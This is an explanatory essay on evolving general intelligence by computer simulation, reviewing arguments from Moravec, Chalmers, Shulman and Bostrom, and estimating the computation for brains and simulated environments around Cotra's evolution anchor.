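# Simulating evolution on computers to produce general intelligence: starting conditions, the cost of the environment, and which details can be left out

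## What does it mean to evolve intelligence on a computer, and why might it work?

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer procedure that starts with a collection of candidate designs, tests them, discards the worse ones and refills the collection with slightly altered copies of the better ones. Biological evolution is a related process that led from the first self-copying molecules to human beings over roughly four billion years. Running an evolutionary process on computers is one proposed way to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. This might work because evolution has already produced general intelligence at least once, on Earth. But it had a whole planet and a very long time, and nobody knows how much of either a simulation would have to reproduce.

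### Evolution as a procedure

Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals differ (variation), that offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and that some kinds of individual tend to leave more offspring than others (selection). None of these conditions depends on living matter, so a program can meet all three.

Suppose a programmer wants simulated creatures that can find food on a flat, walled field. Each creature has a simple body and a brain of 1,000 artificial neurons with ten connections each. Its *genome*, the heritable description that mutates, is a list of 10,000 numbers. The *encoding* is the rule that turns this list into a creature. Here, each number sets the strength of one connection. A different encoding might treat the numbers as instructions for growing a brain, so a single mutation could change thousands of connections. The program fills 1,000 genomes with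 random numbers, and the creatures built from them make up the first *population*.

All 1,000 creatures then live on the field for 100 simulated seconds while the program counts the food pellets each one eats. That count is the *fitness function*, the measure used to choose which variants reproduce. Most creatures in the first round sit still or drive in circles, but a few hit a pellet by chance, which is enough to rank them above the rest. The program keeps the best 100 genomes, makes ten copies of each, and adds a small random change to a few numbers in every copy. These 1,000 copies are the next *generation*. Most of the changes are harmful or have no effect. Occasionally one makes a creature turn slightly towards food, and that creature leaves ten copies while most others leave none. After 500 generations the field may hold creatures that steer well, even though no one programmed a rule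 for steering.

Natural evolution does not score organisms against a fixed objective. In *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter*, a DeepMind proposal for growing intelligence in an artificial world, Gregor and Besse (2021) call it perhaps unfortunate that machine-learning researchers use the word "evolution" for procedures that do. Selecting for a fixed objective tends to produce a few similar winners, whereas natural evolution produces very different organisms that live side by side and alter one another's surroundings. It is also hard to write an objective that imitates nature. Gregor and Besse point out that if the program rewarded each act of reproduction, a predator could raise its score by killing its young and breeding again. A designer can instead drop the score and have creatures divide when they gather enough energy and die when they run out. Fitness then depends on whatever traits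 help creatures survive and reproduce in the simulated world. Many designs fall between these two, so Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, treat evolutionary processes as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions.

This choice matters for evolving general intelligence. Counting pellets is easy, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure intelligence, and selection by survival alone may favour creatures that are merely fast, armoured or fertile.

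### The argument from evolution to AI

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Moravec (1976) thought animal evolution suggested that intelligence is easier to construct than people tend to assume. Octopuses and vertebrates both descend from something like a hydra, which has only a primitive net of nerves, yet large brains and image-forming eyes evolved separately in both lines. He described a film in which an octopus, after probing for a long time without success, pulls the cork out of a bowl to get at the lobster inside. Birds do some kinds of learning better than most mammals, using regions of the forebrain that mammals lack.

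The second step in Moravec's argument was that finding the best assembly of parts takes a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parts, unless the builder works in stages. Twenty parts with two options each have about a million combinations. Perfecting four groups of five separately takes only 4 × 32 = 128 trials, plus whatever it takes to fit the groups together. Evolution worked in such stages, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs to animals, and the same calculation applies to engineers. Moravec concluded that if a thing has evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. He compared the situation with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. He thought the missing ingredient was computing power, and estimated that the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million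 times too slow to match nervous systems at tasks such as seeing.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a memo on a related Moravec paper that survives in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagrees with Moravec about the importance of processing power. It says there is no guarantee that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. Artificial evolution is one possible reply, since the search would have to find the ideas by itself, but it would need much more computation.

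In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) argued from two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then we can produce AI before long. He concluded that, barring disaster or a decision not to build it, there will be AI before long. By "before long" he meant within centuries. The support for the second premise is that evolution works without foresight, so people, who have some, should in principle produce intelligence much faster. Chalmers noted that a sceptic could say evolution had supernatural or other non-mechanical help, enormous luck, or a history too complex ever to duplicate artificially. He responded by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who appeals to miracles or extraordinary luck must deny the first. This doesn't answer the objection about complexity, because someone can accept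 that every step was mechanical and nonmiraculous and still doubt that a computer could hold enough of them.

Chalmers considered artificial evolution as one of several routes, alongside brain emulation, machine learning and direct programming, and acknowledged that all of them had so far proved surprisingly difficult. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) made the bolder claim that an "AI-generating algorithm", one that bootstraps itself from simple beginnings to general intelligence, is "the only approach that we are certain can work", because on Earth it already has. However, what worked on Earth was evolution with the planet's chemistry, oceans and time, and Clune himself calls the computation involved unfathomable. He proposes to find and run abstractions of whatever drove that success, but Earth's record doesn't prove that the abstractions will work.

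### Two versions of the argument

Two quite different claims are mixed together here, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pulled them apart.

The *argument from problem difficulty* uses evolution only as evidence about how hard the problem is. A blind process found a design for human-level intelligence, so such designs cannot be terribly rare or well hidden, and engineers will probably find one too, by whatever method they choose. *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, by Shulman, describes evolution's achievement as an upper bound on difficulty. Mutation explores small changes to existing designs, while people can use theory and planning, and have achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission, both relatively hard for evolution to create. The argument's weak point is the inference that engineers can succeed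 because evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom note that this inference needs separate evidence of human cleverness, and that a reader who is optimistic enough about human cleverness doesn't need evolution as a premise.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* says that computers can do the evolving. Its premises are as follows.

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
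3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, the cumulative optimisation power that natural selection exerted in our evolutionary past.

The conclusion is that people will soon be able to get results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence, by running genetic algorithms (evolutionary algorithms like the one in the pellet example).

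The first premise is well enough established by biology. The second depends on the technical term "non-hard." Intelligence is non-hard if a smooth path of small improvements leads to it from the simplest nervous systems, so that most planets with life end up with it, and hard if evolving it took luck that almost no planet has. Our existence alone can't show which is true, because observers always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. Relevant evidence includes the dates of the major steps in life's history and cases of convergent evolution, in which the same trait appears independently in separate lineages, as with Moravec's octopus.

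Evidence on the third premise comes from neuron counts, hardware trends and estimates of how much waste a designer could eliminate. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that the information-handling capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during our evolution. But this growth rate doesn't show how much more computing power is needed. Shulman and Bostrom found that simply matching the neurons of the past would be infeasible even after another century of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing performance. Feasibility therefore depends on how much computation cleverer search could save. They did not try to estimate this precisely, and relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

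The argument in the numbered list also depends on an unstated assumption that the simulated world offers and rewards things comparable to those in nature. Otherwise, equal optimisation power would not give comparable results. A billion years of selection on the pellet field would produce creatures that are very good at finding pellets, but probably none that could do mathematics. Shulman and Bostrom were aware of this. Their figures covered only nervous systems, not bodies or surroundings, and they observed that evolution had a physically realistic world "for free" where a programmer would have to compute one. They thought the best world for evolving intelligence was unlikely to be the one that copies nature most closely, and suggested that an artificial world built to reward abstract reasoning over quick reflexes might well be more efficient. In their paper, this is only a reasonable guess.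 Evidence that could support or undermine it comes from experiments with artificial life, comparisons of creatures raised in rich and plain worlds, and, less directly, AI systems built without simulating evolution.

### Repeating history or borrowing the method

"Simulating evolution" can mean repeating what happened on Earth, or enough of it that the same causes are at work. It can also mean using variation, inheritance and selection in a world of the designer's choosing. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) make this distinction in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, which reviews an estimate by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had used the computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history as a rough upper limit on what it would take to train a transformative AI. Ahuja and Schmidt separate what evolution in fact took from what people would need to reach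 human-level intelligence "in an evolution-flavoured way" with modern tools, and remark that Cotra's critics do not make the distinction explicit. One critic estimated the computation needed to simulate a world down to its atoms, while another suggested the video game Minecraft as a yardstick. Their figures differ by dozens of orders of magnitude (factors of ten), largely because they are estimates of different things.

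Gregor and Besse propose a world that borrows neurons from biology instead of evolving them. Its basic elements are small neural networks on a grid, far coarser than atoms, which exchange signals and energy under physics-like rules. Organisms would have to assemble themselves from these elements. Gregor and Besse say they build in neurons to keep the computation manageable. Other omissions are even easier to defend. Shulman and Bostrom note that computers run on electricity, so a simulation doesn't need to re-evolve the molecules that cells use to handle energy.

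Evolution produced intelligence on Earth, so a faithful replay should too, if Earth was not absurdly lucky. But a faithful replay would need far more computing power than any computer has. Each simplification reduces the computation needed but also makes the simulation less like the only case known to have worked. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the least detailed world in which natural selection might still produce intelligence. They made little progress, and saw that even a successful answer would rest on speculation about what evolution could possibly require rather than on what it did require.

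### What a simulated evolution costs

Either project has a price in computation. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication; FLOP/s is the number of such steps per second. The total is

total FLOP = runs × simulated seconds × creatures alive × (brain FLOP/s + body-and-world FLOP/s per creature)

"Runs" is the number of times the whole history has to be simulated to get one success. If each attempt has one chance in a hundred, the designer should expect to need about a hundred. "Simulated seconds" means time inside the simulated world, which may pass faster or slower than real time, and "creatures alive" is the average number at any moment. The last bracket separates the computation for the brains from each creature's share of the computation for everything else: its body, the ground under it, the food, and any weather. Cotra's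 estimate, as Ahuja and Schmidt set it out, multiplies seconds by population by the FLOP/s of an average ancestor's brain, which is the same formula with a single run and no computation for the world.

The pellet field shows how it works. There is one run. Five hundred generations of 100 seconds make 50,000 simulated seconds, and 1,000 creatures are alive throughout. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, according to Shulman and Bostrom, so a brain of 1,000 neurons takes 10^6. Let each creature's share of the field and its own body come to 10^7. Then

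1 × 50,000 × 1,000 × (10^6 + 10^7) = 5.5 × 10^14 FLOP

A machine that sustains 10^12 FLOP/s would finish the run in about nine minutes. Simulating the world takes ten elevenths of the computation, and simulating the brains takes the rest. The formula has no term for evolution itself because copying 1,000 genomes of 10,000 numbers 500 times takes only about 5 × 10^9 steps, or about a hundred-thousandth of the total. Shulman and Bostrom note that the fitness function typically takes most of the computation in an evolutionary algorithm, because measuring a creature's fitness requires simulating its life.

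With these numbers, doubling the size of the brains would raise the total only from 5.5 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^14 FLOP, while halving the computation for the world would cut it to 3 × 10^14. However, the world's computation per creature can depend on the population size. If the field takes 10^10 FLOP/s to compute no matter how many creatures are on it, reducing the population from 1,000 to 100 raises each creature's share tenfold, to 10^8 FLOP/s, but lowers the total by only about 8 per cent.

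## How much computation did the brains of our evolutionary past perform?

To apply the formula to Earth, we need to estimate how long brains have been evolving, how many animals were alive at a typical moment, and how much arithmetic it takes to imitate one of their brains. Two published estimates do this for brains alone. Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons, mostly in insects, and gave a range thirteen orders of magnitude wide. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, counted tiny worms and gave a central estimate of about 10^41 FLOP. The two nearly agree at the low end once we correct an apparent error in the insect estimate, though largely by coincidence.

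### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation by counting neurons rather than organisms, because most organisms have no brain to simulate. The world holds some 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other single cells without a nucleus), compared with about 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people. For the sake of the estimate, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the key insights for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old.

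They began with insects, which dominate animal life on land by weight. A honeybee's brain has just under a million neurons, an ant's about 250,000 and a fruit fly's about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom chose to err on the high side and gave every insect the brain of a fruit fly:

10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons = 10^24 neurons

They then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, from copepods (tiny crustaceans) to birds and mammals, giving a total of 10^25 neurons alive at any moment. Before agriculture, humans had less than a ten-millionth of that total, since there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^11 neurons each.

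The computation needed to simulate one neuron depends on how detailed the model is. The simple model behind the pellet-eating creatures takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. A Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electric currents across the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. A multicompartmental model divides the neuron's branches into many short pieces and computes the voltage in each, which adds another three or four orders of magnitude. A model that describes whole groups of neurons at once could need two or three orders of magnitude less computation than the simple model.

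Shulman and Bostrom wanted to fit a billion years of evolution into a run of one year, so their computer has to work a billion times faster than life. The speed it needs is

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron

A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, and multiplying by that turns the speed into a total.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
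| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^43 to 1.2 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small. To get 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to take only a thousandth of a FLOP/s, or one arithmetic step every 17 minutes. They don't show the multiplication, so it is hard to tell what caused the error.

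The correction strengthens their claim that a century of Moore's law would not be enough. They compared the range with the K computer, then the fastest in the world at 10^16 FLOP/s, and assumed that ordinary computers gain an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. At that pace, reaching 10^31 FLOP/s would take almost exactly a century, which leaves the claim very little margin. Reaching the corrected figure of 10^34 would take about 120 years.

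Totals are better than speeds for comparing estimates, because a simulation that runs for ten years instead of one needs a tenth of the speed but performs the same number of operations. The corrected range is about 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 total FLOP.

### Counting worms

Cotra, by contrast, wanted to forecast when people could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She compared the computation needed for training with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. The *evolution anchor* is the total computation performed by animal brains over evolutionary history, starting with the earliest neurons.

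Virtually all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first ones to the time when animals split from other organisms with complex cells, about 600 million years ago. She rounded this to 10^16 seconds. For the population she turned to nematodes, a group of mostly minute worms, and took 10^21 as the middle of an estimated range of 10^20 to 10^22 alive at once. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals. Cotra allows roughly one operation per second per synapse, which she rounded up to 10^4 FLOP/s for the whole worm. The anchor is then

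10^16 seconds × 10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

On Cotra's figures, the world's nematodes together perform more computation than its people. A human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, as much as a hundred billion nematodes, but there are more than a hundred billion nematodes for every person. Today's seven billion or so people perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s in total, slightly less than the nematodes' 10^25. For most of the past the gap was much larger. Before agriculture, ten million people would have performed 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' total. Cotra therefore assumed that the average creature in the sum was about as complex as a nematode.

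Her comparison covers the smallest brains and the largest but skips the insects in between. Suppose each neuron in Shulman and Bostrom's fruit-fly brains has 100 synapses, which is a low guess. By Cotra's rule each brain then performs 10^7 FLOP/s, and 10^19 of them perform 10^26, ten times as much as all the worms. If the typical insect has 3,000 neurons instead, the insects come to only a third of the worms. So they might raise the anchor by an order of magnitude or more, or barely change it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the forecast, treats all animals other than nematodes as a rounding error. That is defensible only because a factor of ten is small beside the other uncertainties. (The same essay gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP; Cotra's own figure is 10^41.)

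### Why the two estimates agree, and what could move them

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is only three times smaller than the corrected lower end of the insect estimate. The match is less of an independent confirmation than it looks, because two large differences happen to cancel. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10^21 worms have about 3 × 10^23, some thirty times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25. But 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is 33 FLOP/s per neuron, about thirty times more than the lowest per-neuron figure in the insect estimate. Both estimates therefore give 10^25 FLOP/s for the whole living world. The remaining factor of three arises because a billion years is 3 × 10^16 seconds and Cotra used 10^16.

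The choice of neuron model matters far more than that. It accounts for all ten orders of magnitude between the ends of the corrected range, because Shulman and Bostrom hold everything else fixed. Using Hodgkin–Huxley neurons for Cotra's worms would also raise the evolution anchor's total from 10^41 to about 4 × 10^45 FLOP.

Neither estimate settles how much detail evolution would need. A designer has no reason to copy a real neuron's currents and voltages if a simpler unit can do the same work for the animal. But a neuron's branches may do a good deal of processing of their own, in which case a simple unit would replace only part of a neuron and the simulated brain would need more units. Leaving out detail could also limit evolution itself, because selection can only act on traits that vary. If some of the useful variation in real brains lies in the electrical behaviour of single cells, a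 model without that behaviour would lack that variation, and variation in the wiring might not be enough.

The number of animals in the sum is also a choice. Cotra speaks of the "average ancestor", but today's nematodes and insects are distant cousins of humans, not ancestors. Counting only our direct ancestors would give a much smaller figure. As an invented example, a billion ancestors alive at a time, each with a brain performing 10^9 FLOP/s, would perform 10^34 FLOP over 10^16 seconds, ten million times less than the anchor.

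However, that smaller sum relies on hindsight. A designer who starts from simple creatures can't know which of them will have intelligent descendants. If any of many lineages might have become intelligent, all of them should be counted as attempts. The cousins were also our ancestors' food, competitors and parasites, so a simulation that left them out would have to replace them with something. But a simulation doesn't necessarily need 10^21 of them, because the size of natural populations depends on how many creatures their habitats can feed, not on how many a simulation would need.

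The exact starting date makes little difference as long as the count begins with the first nervous systems. Cotra uses 600 million years and Shulman and Bostrom use a billion, a difference of less than a factor of two. Both estimates also apply modern numbers of animals to the whole period. Insects have existed for less than half of the billion years, but this error is also small at this scale.

Starting with the first cells would greatly increase the estimate, mainly because of the number of prokaryotes to simulate. The extra time adds only a factor of four to seven. But if each of 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes took one operation per second, simulating them for four billion years would take about 6 × 10^47 FLOP, some six million times the evolution anchor. Shulman and Bostrom mention an argument by Eric Baum, a researcher who has written on evolution and machine intelligence, that some developments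 relevant to AI predate neurons. Baum thinks the organisation of the genome gave evolution a valuable way of representing designs. If he is right, the designer of a simulation that begins with worms must either evolve a well-organised genome or invent one.

### Why people read 10^41 as a ceiling

The evolution anchor rests on the assumption that human-designed training methods are about as efficient as natural selection. Readers who accept the argument from problem difficulty expect engineers to do better, so they think the amount of computation evolution used should be more than enough. Ahuja and Schmidt call this amount a "soft upper bound". Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, also finds this reasoning forceful, and thinks that someone who used as much computation as evolution did would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent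 as a human.

Cotra supports the upper bound with the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, which is less than the brains in her estimate perform in one second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, she argues, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. AlphaStar is plainly better at StarCraft than those animals would be, and other trained systems do well at recognising objects and controlling movement, skills that natural selection acted on for a very long time.

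This is good evidence that training can produce particular skills with much less computation than evolution used. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, which AlphaStar does not have. It is even weaker evidence about a simulated evolution that starts from nothing, because AlphaStar learned partly from records of human games, in a world that people had already designed.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a 10 per cent chance of being the best guide to the computation needed with the methods of 2020. She put 80 per cent on anchors that imply less computation, including the amount a human brain performs from birth to adulthood and several extrapolations from the neural networks of the time. She gave the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that training would need even more than the evolution anchor implies. She thought a reader could defend 25 per cent for that last possibility,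 but she didn't see how anyone could defend 50.

Even within the evolution anchor, 10^41 is only the median, so half of the probability lies above it. The distribution has a spread of about five orders of magnitude, and Cotra says she had spent the least time thinking about this anchor.

Cotra's 90 per cent probability that training would take 10^41 FLOP or less assumes that researchers already have the data and environments they need. Somebody rerunning evolution would also have to compute the environment. The same 10^41 FLOP can therefore be ample for training an AI by some better method but too little for a faithful replay of evolution.

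### What a brain-only total leaves out

A neuron fires in response to signals that begin outside the brain, so a program cannot work out what a worm's neurons do without simulating what the worm touches and smells. Sempere objects to the evolution anchor because it leaves out these surroundings, which could take anything from a trivial amount of computation to far more than the brains. The anchor also leaves out bodies, but a brain's output is only useful if it moves something, and natural selection acted on brains together with the muscles, guts and sense organs they served.

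Both estimates also leave out brain growth, treating each brain as already formed and running at a steady rate. Shulman and Bostrom say that a fitness test for evolving AI would plausibly have to include brain development as well as learning and thinking, but their estimate of computation per neuron covers only the firing of existing neurons.

The largest omission may be what happens inside cells. Cotra acknowledges that for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. The worm *C. elegans*, for example, has about 1,000 cells, each with a genome of about 100 million letters. Simulating all of this DNA at one operation per letter per second would take 10^11 FLOP/s, ten million times what Cotra allows for the worm's brain, and would raise the anchor from 10^41 to 10^48 FLOP.

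She did not try to add this computation, or that of the cells from which neurons evolved. She also did not lower the anchor to account for fairly obvious ways of improving on natural selection, such as using smaller populations, and hoped that the two omissions would roughly cancel out. She calls this an easy fudge. It is reasonable for a forecast that gives the anchor a weight of 10 per cent, but there is no particular reason to expect the two corrections to be similar in size.

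Whether a simulation must spend computation on any of this chemistry depends on what the chemistry does. Its role in storing and copying designs is easy to replace, since copying genomes added almost nothing to the computation the pellet program required. But the molecules in a worm's cells also read the genome and build a worm from it. A programmer who replaces them with a list of numbers must supply an encoding that does the same job.

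## What would it cost to simulate the world those brains lived in?

The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP covers only nervous systems, not their environment. Published estimates for simulating the environment run from about 10^28 FLOP, which would add almost nothing to that figure, to 10^60 or more, which would far exceed it. Some of this spread comes from faulty arithmetic, but most comes from choices about how finely to divide the world and how many creatures get detailed surroundings. Nobody knows how either choice affects what evolves, so nobody can say whether 10^41 FLOP would be enough to rerun evolution.

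### Why brains need a world

In 2022, Sempere objected that a program can't compute neurons without also computing their stimuli. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Running AlphaGo means running its neural network and keeping track of the stones, because each move changes the position the network considers next. Tracking the stones takes almost no computation, but simulating a sea floor might take a great deal.

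Recording the stimuli in advance wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a programmer recorded everything a real worm touched and smelled for a minute and fed the recording to a simulated worm. The first time the simulated worm turned left where the real one had turned right, the recording would stop matching its location. If a worm chooses between left and right once a second, covering every possible minute would take 2^60, or about 10^18, recordings. Simulating the soil is easier. The soil also serves as part of the fitness function, since it determines whether turning left leads to food.

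Ahuja and Schmidt summarise a review of Cotra's report in which Jennifer Lin makes a similar objection. She adds that a simulation has to include the parts of bodies that connect brains to the world, such as sense organs and limbs. Lin thinks the simulated world could take a significant fraction of the computation needed to rerun evolution, though she gives no figure. She doesn't expect it to slow progress towards transformative AI, given how good virtual reality already is.

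Misha Yagudin, who discussed the objection with Sempere, suggested a way to judge how much it matters. If the world adds 10 per cent to the brains' computation, the addition is within the model's precision. If it takes as much as the brains, that is concerning; if it takes ten times as much, the anchor is a mistake; and if it takes ten billion times as much, the result is "a disaster". Cotra's worms perform 10^25 FLOP in each simulated second, so on this scale a world of 10^24 FLOP/s is harmless and one of 10^26 is not. (FLOP/s here always means operations per simulated second, however long the computer takes over them.)

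### Does a brain take more computation than its surroundings?

Cotra thought that running a model would probably take more computation than running its environment. She considered this clear for models that work only with text, code, images or sound, because supplying the data takes hardly any computation. She also thought that some abstract mathematical environments might take very little computation and still be rich enough for extremely intelligent agents. She was less sure about simulated worlds with complicated physics or other creatures. Her evidence there was that programs playing video games used roughly as much computation as the games did. Those programs still played imperfectly, so larger ones could keep improving in the same games. Any other intelligent agents that a world needed could be copies of the one in training.

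This reasoning works for large brains. Sempere estimates that Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks, takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, the combined peak speed of a recommended processor and graphics card. If each creature had its own copy of the game, this would add only 0.05 per cent to the computation for a human brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s. But the game would take 50,000 times as much computation as a fruit fly's brain, at 10^7 FLOP/s, and 50 million times as much as a nematode's, at 10^4 FLOP/s.

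Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has the same two regimes. The round numbers here are illustrative, not measurements of any particular system. A language model performs about two FLOP per parameter (adjustable number) to produce each fragment of a word. With 10^11 parameters and 50 fragments a second, it uses 10^13 FLOP/s. If the model is learning to program, its environment is a computer that runs the code, which might take 10^11 FLOP/s. The model therefore uses a hundred times as much computation as its environment, as Cotra expected.

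Researchers often train simulated four-legged robots thousands at a time, in simulators that run on graphics processors. If a processor performing 10^13 FLOP/s keeps 10,000 robots moving in real time, simulating each robot's body and patch of ground takes up to 10^9 FLOP/s. A network with 100,000 connections that chooses an action 50 times a second takes only 10^7 FLOP/s, so the world takes up to a hundred times as much computation as the brain. Moving the simulator from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor makes the run faster and cheaper, because graphics processors perform far more operations per second and per dollar. But the number of operations may stay the same, in which case the saving doesn't appear in a FLOP total.

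Cotra was forecasting the training of one large model, and her view is well supported for that case. But the evolution anchor adds up the computation of a vast number of tiny brains, and simulating the environment of a tiny brain takes more computation than simulating the brain itself. One defense of the anchor is that the 10^41 FLOP could instead go to a single large model that plays fairly simple games for an enormously long time, with a negligible share used to run the games. That may well be a better use of the computation, but it is a different project from simulating evolution, and evolution's success on Earth is much weaker evidence that simple games would be enough.

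### A graphics card for every ten metres of Earth

A more direct reply to Sempere is to work out how good a world one could compute without noticeably raising the total. If the brains take 10^25 FLOP/s, another 4 × 10^24 for the world raises the bill by 40 per cent, which hardly matters when the anchor is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres. Then

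4 × 10^24 FLOP/s ÷ 5 × 10^14 m² = 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s per square metre

A square 10 metres on each side gets a hundred times that, about 10^12 FLOP/s, which is roughly what a good graphics card can do. Such a card can compute quite detailed physics for a patch of ground the size of a large room, so the computation needed for a tolerable simulation of Earth appears to fall within the margin of error.

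The trouble is the number of worms. Spreading 10^21 nematodes over 5 × 10^12 squares puts 200 million of them in each, and all of them have to share one card. Each worm's share of the world is then

4 × 10^24 FLOP/s ÷ 10^21 worms = 4,000 FLOP/s

At ten updates a second, 4,000 FLOP/s allows 400 arithmetic steps per update. That might be enough to track a worm's position, the concentration of a few chemicals and a collision with a neighbour, but not to simulate a muscular body pushing through wet soil. The creatures on the pellet field each had 10^7 FLOP/s for their bodies and surroundings, 2,500 times as much, and their world was a flat floor with food on it.

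If each worm needs something like a modest graphics card of its own, at 10^11 FLOP/s, the total becomes

10^21 worms × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^48 FLOP

This is ten million times the evolution anchor, which on Yagudin's scale is well past a mistake. (Simulating the worms' DNA would take about as much again, if the simulation needed that too.)

A defender of the lower figure can argue that worms matter little and the detail should go to large animals, which is reasonable for the last part of the history. The same total computation would give each of ten billion human-sized creatures 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings. But the earliest animals with neurons were tiny, and no human-sized creatures would exist at that stage. The designer would have to assume that nervous systems could evolve for their first few hundred million years in a very crude world and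 still be ready for a detailed one. Photorealism also measures only how a scene looks to a person, so a realistic-looking stick would still be useless as a tool if the program had no way to split or sharpen it.

A planet a tenth the size, with more of it habitable, would also reduce the computation needed. So would simulating empty places in less detail than busy ones, but this makes it harder to keep the world consistent. When an animal walks into a valley simulated in low detail, the program has to fill in the fallen trees, seeds and scents that a finer simulation would have left there. These details must agree with what other animals have already seen or done, so the program has to store more data to save computation. Neighbouring areas also affect one another, because water, animals and smells cross the boundaries. Sealing off each area would avoid this, but it would also prevent migration.

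The need for squares to exchange information limits how fast the simulation can run, whatever the FLOP budget. To fit 10^16 seconds into one year, the computer has to run about 300 million times faster than life. If neighbouring squares exchange updates every hundredth of a simulated second, each update has to finish in about 3 × 10^-11 real seconds, in which time light travels about a centimetre. The hardware for two neighbouring squares, each as powerful as hundreds of millions of graphics cards, would therefore have to sit within a centimetre of each other. If the run were allowed to take a thousand years, they could be about ten metres apart.

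Even if simulating the world now takes less computation than simulating the brains, it may also come to dominate the total later. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a critique by the blogger Meandering Moose, Cotra's forecast allows better training methods to cut the evolution anchor's computation to as little as 0.001 per cent of its 2020 level. That would take the brains from 10^41 FLOP to 10^36. But better methods for training neural networks don't necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate soil or weather. If the world still took 4 × 10^40 FLOP, the total would fall by a factor of only 3.5, instead of the forecast's 100,000.

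### How the total grows with detail

Most of the recomputed figures below multiply the computation per simulated second by 10^16 seconds, the period Cotra used. The sunlight estimates count a billion years of energy.

| What the estimate covers | Published total (FLOP) | Recomputed total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Minecraft | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 |
| Earth's atmosphere | 4 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^27 |
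| A graphics card for each 10-metre square | 4 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^40 |
| 10^11 FLOP/s of world for each worm | 10^48 | 10^48 |
| Sunlight, used as efficiently as a human body | 2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^46 |
| Sunlight, used as efficiently as a human brain | 6 × 10^40 | 2 × 10^47 |
| Sunlight, from the physical limit on computing | 10^45 | 10^43 to 10^46 |
| Every atom, one operation a second | 10^70 | 10^60 |

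The Minecraft figure is the easiest to check and the least informative. Ahuja and Schmidt multiplied the speed of the recommended hardware by 10^16 seconds. That covers one game world displayed for one player, and most of the hardware's speed is in the graphics card that draws the display. Running one copy for each of 10^21 worms would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP. The difference of 21 orders of magnitude depends entirely on whether the creatures can share a world, not on how detailed the game is, and a single copy of Minecraft could not hold 10^21 objects of any kind.

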